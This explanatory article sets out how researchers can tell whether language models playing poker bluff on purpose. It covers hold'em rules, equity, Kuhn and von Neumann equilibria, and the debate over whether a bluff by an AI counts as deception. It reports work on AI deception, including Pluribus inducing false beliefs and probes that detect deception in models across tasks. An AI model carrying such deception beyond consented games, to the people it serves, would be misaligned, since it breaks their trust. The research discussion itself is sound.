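# Measuring bluffing in language-model poker: how to tell whether a model's bets conceal its cards on purpose

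## What happens in a hand of poker, and what does a language model see?

A bluff is a bet with a weak hand, made in the hope that the other players will give up theirs. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can play poker when software describes the state of the game in text and the model replies with a move. Researchers have run such games since at least 2023, because poker players must act without knowing their opponents' cards. A model that bets a weak hand may have planned a bluff, but it may also have misread its cards, followed a habit of betting in that kind of position, or chosen the bet by chance. Telling these explanations apart takes some game theory and a careful record of play.

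*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) seated seven language models at one table for 1,000 hands. In one hand that illustrates the difficulty, xAI's Grok held the ace of hearts and the eight of clubs (A♥8♣), and DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name, held K♣J♣.

| Round | Shared cards on the table | What happened | Pot afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preflop | none | Grok raises to $30, DeepSeek calls, the others fold | $75 |
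| Flop | 2♦ 10♦ 3♠ | Grok bets $40, DeepSeek calls | $155 |
| Turn | 2♦ 10♦ 3♠ 2♣ | Grok bets $105, DeepSeek folds | $260, including Grok's own $105 |

Grok's two cards had not paired with anything. In its private note with the flop bet, Grok wrote that the flop "completely misses" its hand and gave "air, fold equity" as its reason for betting. Air is slang for a worthless hand, and fold equity is what a bet gains when opponents fold. Singla and colleagues present the hand as a bluff.

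But Grok was ahead when DeepSeek folded, because both players could use the pair of twos on the table and Grok's ace outranked DeepSeek's king. The record shows the cards, the bets, the fold and the wording of Grok's note. Whether it shows a bluff depends on what counts as one and on how far a model's note can serve as evidence of why it bet.

### The rules of no-limit hold'em

The game in the table is no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. Each player gets two private cards, called hole cards. The dealer then turns up as many as five community cards, which everyone shares, and a player's hand is the best five cards out of the seven. From lowest to highest, the hands are high card, one pair, two pair, three of a kind, straight (five ranks in a row), flush (five cards of one suit), full house (three of a kind and a pair), four of a kind and straight flush. If two players have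 the same pair, the highest side card usually decides who wins.

Before the first round, two players make forced bets, called the small blind and the big blind, so that there is always something to win. There are four rounds of betting: preflop, when players have only their hole cards; the flop, after three community cards are dealt; the turn, after the fourth; and the river, after the fifth. A player who faces no bet can check, which means staying in without betting, or can bet. A player who faces a bet can fold and give up any claim to the pot, call by matching the bet, or raise by putting in more. "No-limit" means that a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips; betting the whole stack is called going all-in.

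In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) give their models a sample hand that shows how bets add up to the pot. Two players post blinds of 50 and 100. The small blind raises to 200, the big blind raises to 800 and the small blind calls, which makes a pot of 1,600. On the flop the big blind checks, the small blind bets 1,600 and the big blind calls, which brings the pot to 4,800. Both check on the turn and on the river, and the hand ends in a showdown, where the players compare cards and the better hand wins the pot. The flop bet was the size of the pot. Players usually describe bets as fractions of the pot because a bet of 1,600 would put far less pressure on an opponent if the pot already held 10,000.

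A hand can also end without a showdown. If everyone else folds, the last player left takes the pot without having to show any cards, which makes bluffing possible.

A spot is the public cards, the betting so far, the pot and the stacks when a player makes a decision. It doesn't include the player's hole cards, so a test can compare what a model does with strong and with weak cards in the same spot.

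### Equity and range

Equity is the share of the pot that a hand would win on average if there were no more betting. On the turn in the opening hand, 44 cards were neither in a player's hand nor on the table. Only six of them, three kings and three jacks, would have put DeepSeek ahead. Grok's equity was therefore 38 out of 44, or about 86%, worth roughly $134 of the $155 in the pot before the last bet.

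That figure uses DeepSeek's actual cards, which Grok could not see. If DeepSeek had held 10♠9♠ instead, it would have had a pair of tens, and Grok's A♥8♣ would have had an equity of about 7%, because only the three remaining aces would have won Grok the hand. Equity depends on the opponent's cards, so a report should always state which hand or hands it was measured against.

Players handle the uncertainty by thinking in ranges. A range is the set of hands a player could hold at a given point, with a probability for each. Before the betting starts there are 1,326 possible pairs of hole cards, and every action makes some of them more likely and others less. *POKERBENCH* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a player who goes all-in only with two aces. Opponents who know this fold nearly every hand, so the player earns almost nothing from the best starting hand in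 the game.

A hand's equity against everything an opponent might hold can be much higher than its equity against the hands that would call a bet. Suppose Grok had considered K♣J♣ and 10♠9♠ equally likely and ruled out everything else. Its equity against that range would have been about 47%. But if DeepSeek would fold K♣J♣ and call with 10♠9♠, which gave it a pair of tens, Grok's equity when called would have been only 7%.

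### Two small research games

Full hold'em is too large to analyse by hand. Even the two-player version with fixed bet sizes has on the order of 10¹⁸ states (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, *Bayes' Bluff*, 2012, first presented in 2005). Researchers therefore often use much smaller games that keep the hidden cards and the betting.

Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), cut the game down to three cards, now usually a jack, a queen and a king. Each of two players puts one chip in the pot and takes one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player can check too, which leads to a showdown, or bet one chip. If the second player bets, the first player folds or calls. Nobody can raise. Six deals and five betting sequences give thirty possible plays.

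Kuhn poker is useful for studying bluffing because hand strength is never in doubt. A jack, the lowest card, loses every showdown, so a bet with it can gain only if the other player folds. Kuhn defined bluffing in his game as betting with this card, and *Skill Issue* (2026) applies the same definition to language models. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) used a larger variant with three players, twenty cards and three rounds of betting.

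Southey and colleagues designed the other standard game, Leduc hold'em, to keep more of the strategy of real poker. The deck has six cards: a jack, queen and king in each of two suits. Each player puts in one chip, receives one private card and bets. The dealer then turns up one public card, and the players bet again. Raises are two chips in the first round and four in the second, and each round allows at most two raises. Under the rules in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), a private card that matches the rank of the public card wins. If neither player has a match, the higher card wins, and equal cards split the pot.

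A jack is the worst starting card in Leduc, but one of the five cards its holder can't see is the other jack. If that jack is dealt as the shared card, the player has a pair, which beats a king. In Kuhn poker, a card's value never changes, so researchers who want to study bets made with weak hands that may improve need Leduc or a larger game.

### How a language model plays

At each decision in a poker game, a program sends the language model a block of text, called the prompt, and waits for a reply. In Provost and colleagues' set-up, the prompt lists the model's hole cards, the community cards, the pot, both stacks, the legal actions, the smallest and largest permitted bet, and the complete betting history in a compact code, where "b200" means a bet or raise to 200 and "k" means a check. The model is instructed to maximise its expected winnings against a strong poker program. Its reply must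 contain one or two sentences of reasoning, a letter for the action and, for a bet, an amount. The program checks the reply, updates the game and moves on to the next decision.

Singla and colleagues supply much more, including statistics on how often each opponent enters pots and raises, and a notebook that the model rewrites after every hand. Their standing instructions also coach the model to think in ranges, plan ahead, and sort opponents into types, one of which is the "nit", an overcautious player. On the turn, Grok justified its bet by saying that nits fold to repeated aggression. That is sensible poker, but the vocabulary was already in the prompt. The prompt also contained Grok's own note from the flop, because the program repeats a model's earlier reasoning back to it later in the hand. The two notes are therefore not independent evidence of what Grok was doing.

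Many current models also write a longer text before they answer, often called thinking or extended reasoning. This text is separate from the few sentences that a model returns with its action, and opponents see neither. In the games run by Singla and colleagues, some models had extended reasoning switched on, while DeepSeek and Qwen, a model from Alibaba, played without it.

The set-up can limit what a model's play reveals. *Can Large Language Models Master Complex Card Games?* (2025) uses a hold'em prompt with a fixed menu of actions, in which raises come in set sizes such as half the pot or the full pot. This makes scoring easier, but such games reveal much less about whether a model's bet sizes give away its cards. Software also sometimes acts in the model's place. If a reply is garbled, the program of Singla and colleagues tries to recover the intended move from the text and, if that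 fails, checks or folds. It also folds for a model that takes more than two minutes. Because these defaults never bet, they can hide a bluff but cannot create one. The fallback rate was below 2% for every model.

A good log includes the prompts, replies, reasoning, all hole cards and the result. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) have put full transcripts and hand-by-hand records of the games from *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. For most decisions, Singla and colleagues also store an estimate of equity, which their program calculates by dealing out the remaining cards at random 1,000 times.

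Because the cards are recorded, anyone can check a model's description of its hand. Provost and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 had called K♥J♠ a "strong suited" hand, although the two cards are of different suits. The record can also reveal researchers' mistakes. Singla and colleagues describe a hand in which Kimi, a model from the company Moonshot, held Q♥J♥ with 4♥2♥9♦6♥ on the table and gave a queen-high flush as its reason for betting. They classify this as a hallucination and say that Kimi still needed another heart, but it already had a flush, with two hearts in its hand and three on the table.

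### What researchers can do with a model and not with a person

Southey and colleagues explain that an unknown opponent is hard to study because folded cards stay hidden and a match against a person may last only two or three hundred hands. Neither obstacle applies when the players are language models. The server records every card, which revealed the king and jack that DeepSeek folded, and the number of hands depends mainly on the budget.

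More important for the study of bluffing, a researcher can ask a model the same question many times. One could stop the opening hand at Grok's turn decision and send the identical prompt several hundred times, each time in a new conversation so that the model has no record of its earlier answers. A person would remember the question and might try to be consistent. The model's answers can still differ, because most systems choose their words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports running its models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves plenty of room for variation. Counting the answers gives an estimate of how often the model bets in that situation, which a single hand cannot provide.

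The researcher can then change one thing and query the model again. For example, they can replace A♥8♣ with a strong hand and keep every other word the same, or they can reword the prompt. *Skill Issue* runs Kuhn poker in different languages, including Malay and Hebrew. Rong and colleagues filled all six seats at a table with copies of the same model, so that differences between opponents could not explain its style. They also ran a test in which they reduced one player's stack and left the rest of the table unchanged. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), a benchmark with ten seats, reuses some shuffles and puts a new model in an old one's seat, with the same hands and community cards.

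Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations. Sobotka and colleagues recorded the numbers a model produces internally just before it picks an action, and trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to infer from them which card an opponent was likely to hold. This requires a model whose internals can be downloaded. The companies behind the best-known commercial models do not give outsiders that access, and they may also update their models during an experiment. Singla and colleagues note that model versions drifted during the 27 days in which they collected their hands.

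### Why winnings do not settle the matter

Chip winnings are a poor measure of bluffing. A player can win steadily without ever bluffing, by waiting for strong hands and betting them against opponents who call too often, and luck can outweigh skill over a few hundred hands. In one of the shuffles that Vals AI reused, the same seat always received two aces. Models in that seat finished the hand anywhere from 72 chips down to 467 chips up, and the one that won 467 was betting the best starting hand in poker. The pot also overstates what Grok gained from its turn bet in the opening hand. Grok won $155, but with 86% equity it could have expected about $134 of that from a showdown with no further betting, so DeepSeek's fold added only about $21.

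## When does a bet with a weak hand count as a bluff?

Grok bet $105 on the turn with A♥8♣ on a board of 2♦10♦3♠2♣. That bet is a bluff under some definitions but not others. Four definitions are relevant, and each needs different evidence.

| A bet is a bluff if… | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| the hand falls below a fixed strength | The player's cards and a scale of hand strength |
| observers would expect a stronger hand, and betting earns more than checking or calling | What observers infer from the bet, and what each action earns on average |
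| it belongs to a strategy that profits from hiding the player's cards, whatever the player "thinks" | What the player does with many different hands in the same spot, and what that earns |
| the player makes it in order to cause a false belief | The player's reasons for betting |

### A strength cut-off

The simplest method is to count every bet made with a hand below a chosen strength as a bluff. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) used this method on two programs that are not language models. DQN learns by trial and error which actions work best, while CFR moves towards equilibrium by tracking how much better the actions it didn't take would have done. The two played Leduc hold'em with a full deck of 52 cards. A raise counted as a bluff if the player's private card was a nine or lower and did not pair the shared card.

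A computer can apply this rule to thousands of hands without anyone judging them. But the cut-off is arbitrary. Before the shared card appears, a nine beats at least 28 of the 51 cards the opponent could hold, so the rule counts some raises as bluffs even though the player is more likely to be ahead than behind.

Texas hold'em also has several scales for measuring a hand's strength. Grok's A♥8♣ had not made a pair, but it was ahead of 592 of the 1,035 pairs of hole cards (57%) that an opponent could have held at that point. If the cut-off is an equity of 50%, the bet counts as a bluff when Grok's equity is measured against an even mix of K♣J♣ and 10♠9♠ (47%), but not when it is measured against DeepSeek's actual K♣J♣ (86%).

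Equity when called is a better measure, and it was only 7% if DeepSeek would have called with 10♠9♠ and folded K♣J♣. In that case the bet was a bluff in the usual poker sense, because it would probably lose if called and would gain mainly when the opponent folded. The drawback is that the researcher has to estimate which hands would call.

### What observers would expect

Začiragić and colleagues also give a formal definition with two conditions. Write s(h) for the strength of the player's hand h, and u(h, a) for what action a earns on average with that hand. The bet is a bluff if

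- s(h) is lower than the average strength that observers expect after seeing the bet, and
- u(h, bet) is higher than u(h, check or call).

We can try the condition on strength by scoring each hand by the share of possible opposing hands it beats. Grok's hand scores 57%. If observers think that two-thirds of such bets come from hands that score 90% and one-third from hands that score 30%, they expect an average of 70%, so Grok's bet misrepresents its hand. If everyone at the table knew that Grok bet the turn with any two cards, they would expect about 50%, and the same bet with the same cards would not misrepresent its hand.

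The condition on earnings depends on how DeepSeek would respond. We again assume that it folds K♣J♣ and calls with 10♠9♠, and we ignore any betting on the river. When DeepSeek folds, Grok wins the $155 in the pot. When it calls, Grok loses about $80 on average. If the two hands are equally likely, betting is worth about $37 and checking about $72, so the bet is not a bluff on this definition because checking earns more. Betting earns more only if DeepSeek has K♣J♣ at least 81% of the time.

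This leads to some odd results. A beginner who makes a hopeless attempt to scare off a strong opponent does not count as bluffing, because the attempt loses money. A player with a good but not excellent hand may bet because they expect worse hands to call. This is plainly a value bet, but it meets both conditions if observers would have expected an even stronger hand.

Začiragić and colleagues could only approximate the definition, because computing what observers should believe takes too much processing. Instead, they used the hands that had made the same raise in the same situation, and they used the games' payoffs in place of average earnings. Where more than 70% of those raises were made with a pair, they treated any raise without a pair as misrepresentation. Otherwise, a hand had to be at least half a standard deviation below the average for its type, paired or unpaired. A raise with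 a pair can therefore count as a bluff, even though in their version of Leduc only the same pair in a higher suit can beat it.

### A strategy that profits from hiding the cards

Both of those definitions apply to individual bets. Pluribus's developers explain bluffing as a feature of a whole strategy. Their program, from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em in 2019. Noam Brown, one of its creators, says in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that if the program bet only good hands, its opponents would know to fold. Facebook AI adds that a player who always bluffed would be too predictable and would probably lose a lot of money. Brown says in ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I'm neither shaken nor stirred* that for the program a bluff is "just the way to make the most money".

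On this view, a researcher can't classify Grok's bet from this hand alone, and needs to know what Grok would have done in the same spot with a pair of tens, three threes, or 7♥6♥. If Grok would have bet $105 with some of its best hands and some of its worst, DeepSeek could not tell which it was facing, so Grok's good hands would win more. If Grok bet large only with weak hands, an attentive opponent would soon start calling.

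A bet with a weak hand counts as a bluff only if it hides the player's cards and the strategy profits from hiding them. Provost and colleagues tested a simple program that went all-in on every hand. Its bets revealed nothing about its cards, but it lost 381 big blinds per hundred hands, more than any other player in the study. If every bet with a hand below some strength cut-off counted as a bluff, this program would rank among the most frequent bluffers in poker.

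Language models may not have had such a strategy in early 2026. Provost and colleagues judged that the models they tested based their play on the hand they held rather than on all the hands they could hold. For example, when GPT-5.3 faced a raise in the big blind, it reraised only with its very best cards and called with nearly everything else. An opponent who noticed this could infer from a reraise that it had a strong hand.

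The strategic definition does not depend on why a player bets, so a rigid habit would qualify if it happened to hide the player's cards and make money. The player's reason hardly matters for predicting results at the table, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know whether the model would adjust when the habit stopped working.

### The intention to mislead

Under the most demanding definition, a bet is a bluff only if the player made it in order to make someone believe something false. Grok's notes show a plan to make DeepSeek fold, which is close to a plan to mislead but not the same. DeepSeek had to pay $105 for a share of a $365 pot, so it needed about 29% equity to call. It had 14%, so folding would have been right even if Grok had shown its cards.

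Grok couldn't see this, and intention depends on what the player believed. A player who thinks it is beaten and bets to look strong is bluffing on this definition, even if its hand turns out to be best. A player who bets a worthless hand because it thinks it has a flush is not bluffing.

It is less clear what an intention would be in a computer program. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) discusses a family of theories called functionalism. These theories hold that whether a state is a belief or a desire depends on its role in a system, not on what the system is made of. In one version, wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Other versions also require internal representations of a particular kind.

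The version based on dispositions suggests a test. A player that bets weak hands to mislead should stop when it learns that the opponent can't be misled, for instance because the opponent calls every bet. Pluribus would fail because it played a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents' tendencies (Brown 2019), so it would keep bluffing against someone who never folded. Its strategy profits from what opponents don't know, but its bluffs don't respond to what a particular opponent believes. A language model can at least write a reason for each bet, though that reason may not be what produced the bet.

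### Other explanations for a weak bet

A log that shows a large bet with a poor hand is compatible with at least five explanations besides a planned bluff.

A model that samples its replies will sometimes, by chance, bet a weak hand that it would not bet on most attempts. Such a bet can still be a bluff, because good poker strategies also choose at random between betting and checking with some hands. A strategy differs from noise in that the probability of betting varies with the hand in a way that earns money. Provost and colleagues included a program that chose all its actions at random. It must have bet many weak hands, and it lost 285 big blinds per hundred hands.

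The model may also have misread its cards. GPT-5.3 with its "Extra High" reasoning setting, the best performer in Provost and colleagues' study, misread about 2% of its holdings, mostly by mistaking cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse. The error usually appeared before the flop and persisted through the hand. In one example the model raised with A♥6♠, citing "strong suited playability". Raising with those cards is normal in a two-player game, so the mistake did little harm before the flop. But if three more hearts had appeared on the table, a model that still thought both its cards were hearts would have counted a flush, and might have bet heavily to get a call. The log would show a large bet with no pair and no flush, as it would for a bluff.

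Older models made worse mistakes. Holding K♠4♥ with 2♦6♠5♠5♣5♥ on the table, GPT-4 counted the three fives as five, although a deck has only four, and predicted that the hand would probably end in a tie.

Misread hands matter more when the model rarely bets with weak cards. An error rate of 2% means about 20 misread hands in every thousand, which is too few to explain 300 weak bets but enough to explain most of a dozen. The true rate may be higher, because Provost and colleagues found the errors in the model's reasoning, and a model's reasoning does not always include its reading of its hand.

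A model can also identify its hand correctly but overvalue it. Claude Opus 4.5 held K♥9♠ on the river with 8♣5♠7♥Q♠9♦ on the table. It misread its two cards as suited, which made no difference because no flush was possible, and correctly identified its pair of nines. It judged that the pair was probably the best hand and considered a small bet for value before leaning towards a check. It listed jack-ten and six-four as straights that could beat it, but any six makes a straight on that table, so more hands beat it than it had listed. If it had bet and only better hands had called, a researcher could easily have mistaken the bet for a bluff, even though the bet would have been meant to get a call.

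A semi-bluff is a bet with a weak hand that wins at once if the opponent folds and can still improve to win if the opponent calls. Suppose Grok had held 8♦7♦ on the turn instead of A♥8♣. It would have been behind the opponent's 10♠9♠, which made a pair of tens, but nine of the 44 remaining cards would have given it a flush, for an equity of about 20%. Researchers can choose whether to count semi-bluffs with other bluffs, but they have to state their choice. Semi-bluffs cannot occur on the river, because there are no more cards to come.

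The last explanation is habit. Poker players who raise before the flop often bet again on the flop, whatever they hold, and call this a continuation bet. Grok raised, bet the flop and then bet the turn, as a model would if it had only learned from poker writing that the raiser keeps betting. Such a model would have made the same three moves with two aces. It might still mention fold equity in its note, since poker writers use fold equity to explain continuation bets.

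### Is a bluff a deception?

Park and colleagues argue that it is, at least when Pluribus does it. They define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they do not require the system to have beliefs or goals of its own. What matters for managing risk, they argue, is whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human being. Their evidence is a video of a game against five professionals, in which Pluribus did not have the best cards but made a bet so large that it would normally signal a strong hand, and the others folded. (They call the game heads-up, which means two-player, but it had six players.)

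One video can't show that the behaviour is systematic, although Brown's account of the strategy suggests that it is. It is harder to say whether the professionals believed anything false, because they knew that Pluribus sometimes bluffed. If they thought such a bet was a bluff one time in three, and it was, their belief was correct.

Economists disagree about this case. In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) reports the view of Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani that false beliefs cannot exist in equilibrium, where everyone understands everyone else's strategy. Under Sobel's own definition, an action is deceptive if it leaves the other player's beliefs further from the truth than some other available action would have.

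Suppose a player has a strong hand half the time and always bets it, and bets half of the weak hands. In 100 hands there will be 50 strong bets, 25 weak bets and 25 weak checks. An opponent who knows this strategy and sees a bet will put the chance of a weak hand at one in three, which is correct on average. If the player checks, the opponent will be certain that the hand is weak. Betting a weak hand instead of checking it therefore lowers the probability that the opponent gives to the truth from 100% to 33%. That seems enough to call the bet deceptive, even though the opponent knows the strategy and reasons correctly from it.

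Sobel also requires that a bluff be something the player would not do if the opponent knew the player's cards. By this definition, Grok's $105 bet was not a bluff against DeepSeek's K♣J♣, because DeepSeek should still have folded with the cards face up, and no other bet would have earned Grok more. The same bet would have been a bluff against 10♠9♠, because an opponent with that hand who could see Grok's A♥8♣ would have called.

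Critics of Park and colleagues have focused on consent. In May 2024 the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper suggesting AI systems are already skilled at deceiving* quoted Michael Rovatsos, a professor of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, who pointed out that bluffing is within the rules of poker and that human players know they might be deceived. He also said that AI systems have no concept of deceiving and no intention to do it. But Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds found the case convincing because the paper's definition of deception looks only at the effects of behaviour. Language Log's *AI deception?* (2024) notes that people wrote programs for poker and bridge for decades without anyone describing them in such human terms.

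Players' consent is a good reason not to condemn a poker bluff, but the bluff can still be deceptive. Rovatsos seems to accept this in saying that players know they might be deceived. *The Moral Poker Face*, a paper on the ethics of bluffing, also treats bluffing as a type of deception that some settings allow and even require.

Another reply is that players don't assert anything by betting. A player who puts in $105 has not said "I have a pair of tens". Sobel accepts this and concludes that a bluff need not involve a lie, because a lie requires a message with an agreed meaning. But an action can mislead without such a message, as when an army pretends to attack on one side and then attacks on the other.

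In the card game Bluff, a player puts cards face down and announces their rank, which may be false. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used this game to study language models and counted a move as deceptive if the announced rank did not match the cards. This is far easier to check than a poker bluff because it requires no estimate of what the opponent believes or would do. However, a mismatch does not establish intention, because a model that misread its cards and announced what it thought it had would also count as deceptive.

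The players of Bluff have also agreed to a game in which people may mislead each other, so whether someone has consented to being misled is a separate question from whether the other person has asserted something. Outside games, a person may make a false assertion to someone who has not consented. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993) considers a house seller who tells a buyer that $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price, knowing that a lower offer would do. Negotiators call this bluffing, but it is a lie by standard definitions.

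### Poker bluffs and dishonesty elsewhere

A model's bluffs in poker don't show that it will lie to the people who use it. The prompt in Provost and colleagues' study makes winning the model's "sole objective", and a model can't follow that instruction well without bluffing. Daniel Chavez Heras of King's College London argued similarly that the systems in Park and colleagues' survey were performing as they were supposed to, because their designers built them to do well in settings where deception can help. *The Moral Poker Face* argues that people in everyday life, unlike poker players, don't share the knowledge that bluffing is part of the game, and a model may or may not treat the two situations differently.

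Merrill and Srivastava compared signs of deception in Bluff and four other tasks, including selling used cars and negotiating job offers. Word choices that predicted deception in some tasks predicted it poorly in others, while patterns in the models' internal processing carried over better. However, all five tasks involve false statements, misleading advice or concealment in words, and none involves a bet, so the results don't show whether a model that bluffs often at poker is any more likely than another to deceive a customer.

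## How often should a player bluff?

A player can bluff at a frequency, somewhere between never and with every weak hand, that opponents can't take advantage of. In simple games, a researcher can calculate this frequency exactly with a little algebra and compare a language model's bets with it, provided the calculation's assumptions hold.

### The last bet of a hand

Suppose two players, a bettor and a caller, have reached the river with a pot of P. The bettor's hand is certain either to win or to lose, and the bettor knows which. The bettor can check, which leads to a showdown, or bet B. If the bettor bets, the caller can call or fold.

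Ferguson and Ferguson give an example in *The Endgame in Poker* from stud poker, where most cards lie face up. One player shows 5♦6♠7♦8♥ and has one hidden card, and the opponent shows a pair of kings. The first player wins with a straight if the hidden card is a four or a nine, and loses otherwise.

The bettor should always bet a winning hand, because checking it can't earn more. The question is how often to bet a losing one. A caller risks B to win P + B, so if β is the bluff share, meaning the fraction of bets that are bluffs, a call earns on average

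β(P + B) − (1 − β)B.

Folding earns nothing. Calling and folding are therefore equally good when

**β = B / (P + 2B).**

If the bettor bluffs more than this, the caller should call every time, and if the bettor bluffs less, the caller should fold every time. At exactly this share, the caller is indifferent because calling and folding earn the same on average.

The same reasoning tells us how often the caller should fold. A bluff wins P when the caller folds and loses B when the caller calls. If f is the folding frequency, a bluff earns fP − (1 − f)B on average, while checking a worthless hand earns nothing. The bettor is indifferent between bluffing and checking when

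**f = B / (P + B).**

| Size of bet | Bluff share that makes the caller indifferent | Folding frequency that makes the bluffer indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 25% | 33% |
| The pot | 33% | 50% |
| Twice the pot | 40% | 67% |

Larger bets allow more bluffs because they give the caller worse odds. Grok's bet of $105 into $155 would correspond to a bluff share of 29% if it had come on the river, which is also the equity DeepSeek needed to call. The two numbers match because a caller who beats every bluff and loses to every value bet has equity equal to the bluff share.

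The bluff share is the fraction of a player's bets that are bluffs, and it is easy to confuse with the fraction of weak hands that the player bets. Friedman (1971), in *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker*, considers a pot-sized bet by a player who has the winning hand a quarter of the time, and finds that this player should bluff with one losing hand in six. In 24 hands, the player would have six winners and 18 losers, and would bet all the winners and three of the losers. Three of the nine bets are then bluffs, as the formula requires. With fewer winning hands, the player would have to bluff less often to keep the share at a third, so a researcher who knows only that a model bets a sixth of its weak hands can't tell whether that is too many.

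The formula also stops applying when the bettor has winning hands too often. In Ferguson and Ferguson's solution for a pot-sized bet, this happens once the bettor has a winning hand at least two-thirds of the time. The bettor then bets every hand and the caller always folds, because no more than a third of the bets are bluffs even when the bettor bets every losing hand. A low share of bluffs in this situation is therefore not a sign of timid play.

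The caller's own cards matter too. In the stud example, a caller whose hidden card is a four or a nine knows that the bettor is less likely to have one. Ferguson and Ferguson calculate that, for a pot-sized bet, the bettor should bluff with four losing hands in 35. A caller with a hidden four or nine should always call, and a caller with any other card should fold about 61% of the time. Bluffs make up exactly a third of the bets faced by callers without a four or a nine, and about 37% of the bets faced by callers with one.

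### Equilibrium in Kuhn poker

In Kuhn's three-card game, the pot contains two chips before the betting and a bet is one chip, or half the pot, so the formulas give a bluff share of 25% and a folding frequency of 33%. Kuhn found every equilibrium of the game. If the cards are a jack, a queen and a king, the equilibria are as follows, where γ can be any number from 0 to 1.

| Decision | Jack | Queen | King |
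|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens | Bets with probability γ/3 | Checks | Bets with probability γ |
| Second player acts after a check | Bets with probability 1/3 | Checks | Bets |
| Second player faces a bet | Folds | Calls with probability 1/3 | Calls |
| First player has checked and faces a bet | Folds | Calls with probability 1/3 + γ/3 | Calls |

The first player can bet their kings as often as they like, provided they bet their jacks a third as often. They can bet every king and a third of their jacks, for example, but if they check every king they must never bluff. If they bet at all, they bet three kings for every jack, so a quarter of their bets are bluffs.

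The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. After a check, they bet every king and a third of their jacks. An opponent with a queen considers the two cards equally likely, so a quarter of the bets that opponent faces are again bluffs.

The folding frequency also agrees with the formula. When the first player bluffs with a jack, the second player is equally likely to have a queen or a king. The king always calls and the queen folds two-thirds of the time, so the bluff succeeds a third of the time.

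A simple count of bets can give a different answer. Suppose the first player bets every king. A second player with a jack can then bluff only against a queen, whereas a second player with a king can bet against a queen or against the jacks that the first player checked. Over all deals, only a sixth of the second player's bets are bluffs, even though both players are using equilibrium strategies. A researcher who compared that sixth with the expected quarter would wrongly conclude that the second player bluffs too little. The researcher should instead count only the hands in which the opponent had a queen, or measure how often the player bets each card.

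At equilibrium, the first player loses an average of one chip every 18 hands. Kuhn suggests that the disadvantage comes from having to act first. A model that loses at about this rate as first player may therefore be playing perfectly.

The equilibrium also changes sharply with the size of the bet. If the bet were two chips, equal to the pot, there would be an equilibrium in which players bet only with kings and so never bluffed. The formula would give a bluff share of a third, but a three-card deck has too few middling hands to support it. Krityakierne, Thanatipanonda and Zeilberger (2024), in *von Neumann and Newman Pokers with Finite Decks*, studied a related game in which only the first player can bet. They also found no bluffing with three cards and a pot-sized bet. With four cards, the bettor always bets the highest and bets the lowest half the time, so a third of the bets are bluffs,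 as the formula gives.

### Von Neumann's game and polarised ranges

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed a game with many more hands in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book that founded game theory. Each player receives a random number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely, and the higher number wins. The first player can check, which leads to a showdown, or bet a fixed amount. If the first player bets, the second can call or fold.

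Ferguson and Ferguson derive the equilibrium from three indifference conditions in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. For a pot-sized bet, the first player bets the worst 1/9 of hands and the best 2/9 and checks the rest, so one bet in three is a bluff, as in the simpler game. The second player calls with the best 4/9.

We can check this with a pot of 90 chips and a bet of 90. The table shows what the first player earns on average from each action, counting the pot as money to be won.

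| Share of opposing hands beaten | Checking earns | Betting earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 11% (1/9) | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 45 | 10 |
| 67% (2/3) | 60 | 40 |
| 78% (7/9) | 70 | 70 |
| 100% | 90 | 130 |

A player holding the hand that beats 7/9 of the opponent's hands wins 70 chips on average by either checking or betting. Checking wins 90 chips seven times in nine, which averages 70. If the player bets, the opponent folds five times in nine, which is worth 50 on average. Two times in nine the opponent calls with a worse hand and the player wins 180, which adds 40. Two times in nine the opponent calls with a better hand and the player loses 90, which subtracts 20 and brings the total to 70.

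At 1/9, a bet wins 90 chips five times in nine and loses 90 four times in nine, for an average of 10, the same as checking. The remaining condition is that calling and folding are worth the same with the second player's weakest calling hand. This hand beats every bluff and loses to every value bet. Calling with it wins 180 chips once for every two times it loses 90, for an average of zero, the same as folding.

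Betting becomes polarised because very strong and very weak hands gain more from a bet than hands in the middle. A middle hand gains little because the opponent folds hands that it would mostly have beaten anyway and calls with better ones. At 50%, betting earns the player 35 fewer chips than checking. A very strong hand gains because some worse hands call. A very weak hand gains because it would almost never win a showdown, so it loses little by giving one up.

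The bettor should bluff with the worst hands rather than those just below average. Ferguson and Ferguson explain that all bluffing hands do about equally badly when the opponent calls, but better hands win more often when checked. Bluffing with a middling hand therefore wastes its chance of winning a showdown.

Bluffing itself earns very little. A player who always checked would win 45 chips on average, and the equilibrium strategy wins 50. Strong hands bring in about eight-ninths of the extra five chips, because the opponent has to call some bets that might be bluffs. If the first player stopped bluffing and the opponent noticed, the opponent would stop calling those bets.

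Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas give the ranges for other bet sizes as well.

| Size of bet | Bluffs | Value bets | Opponent calls with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | Worst 10% | Best 30% | Best 60% |
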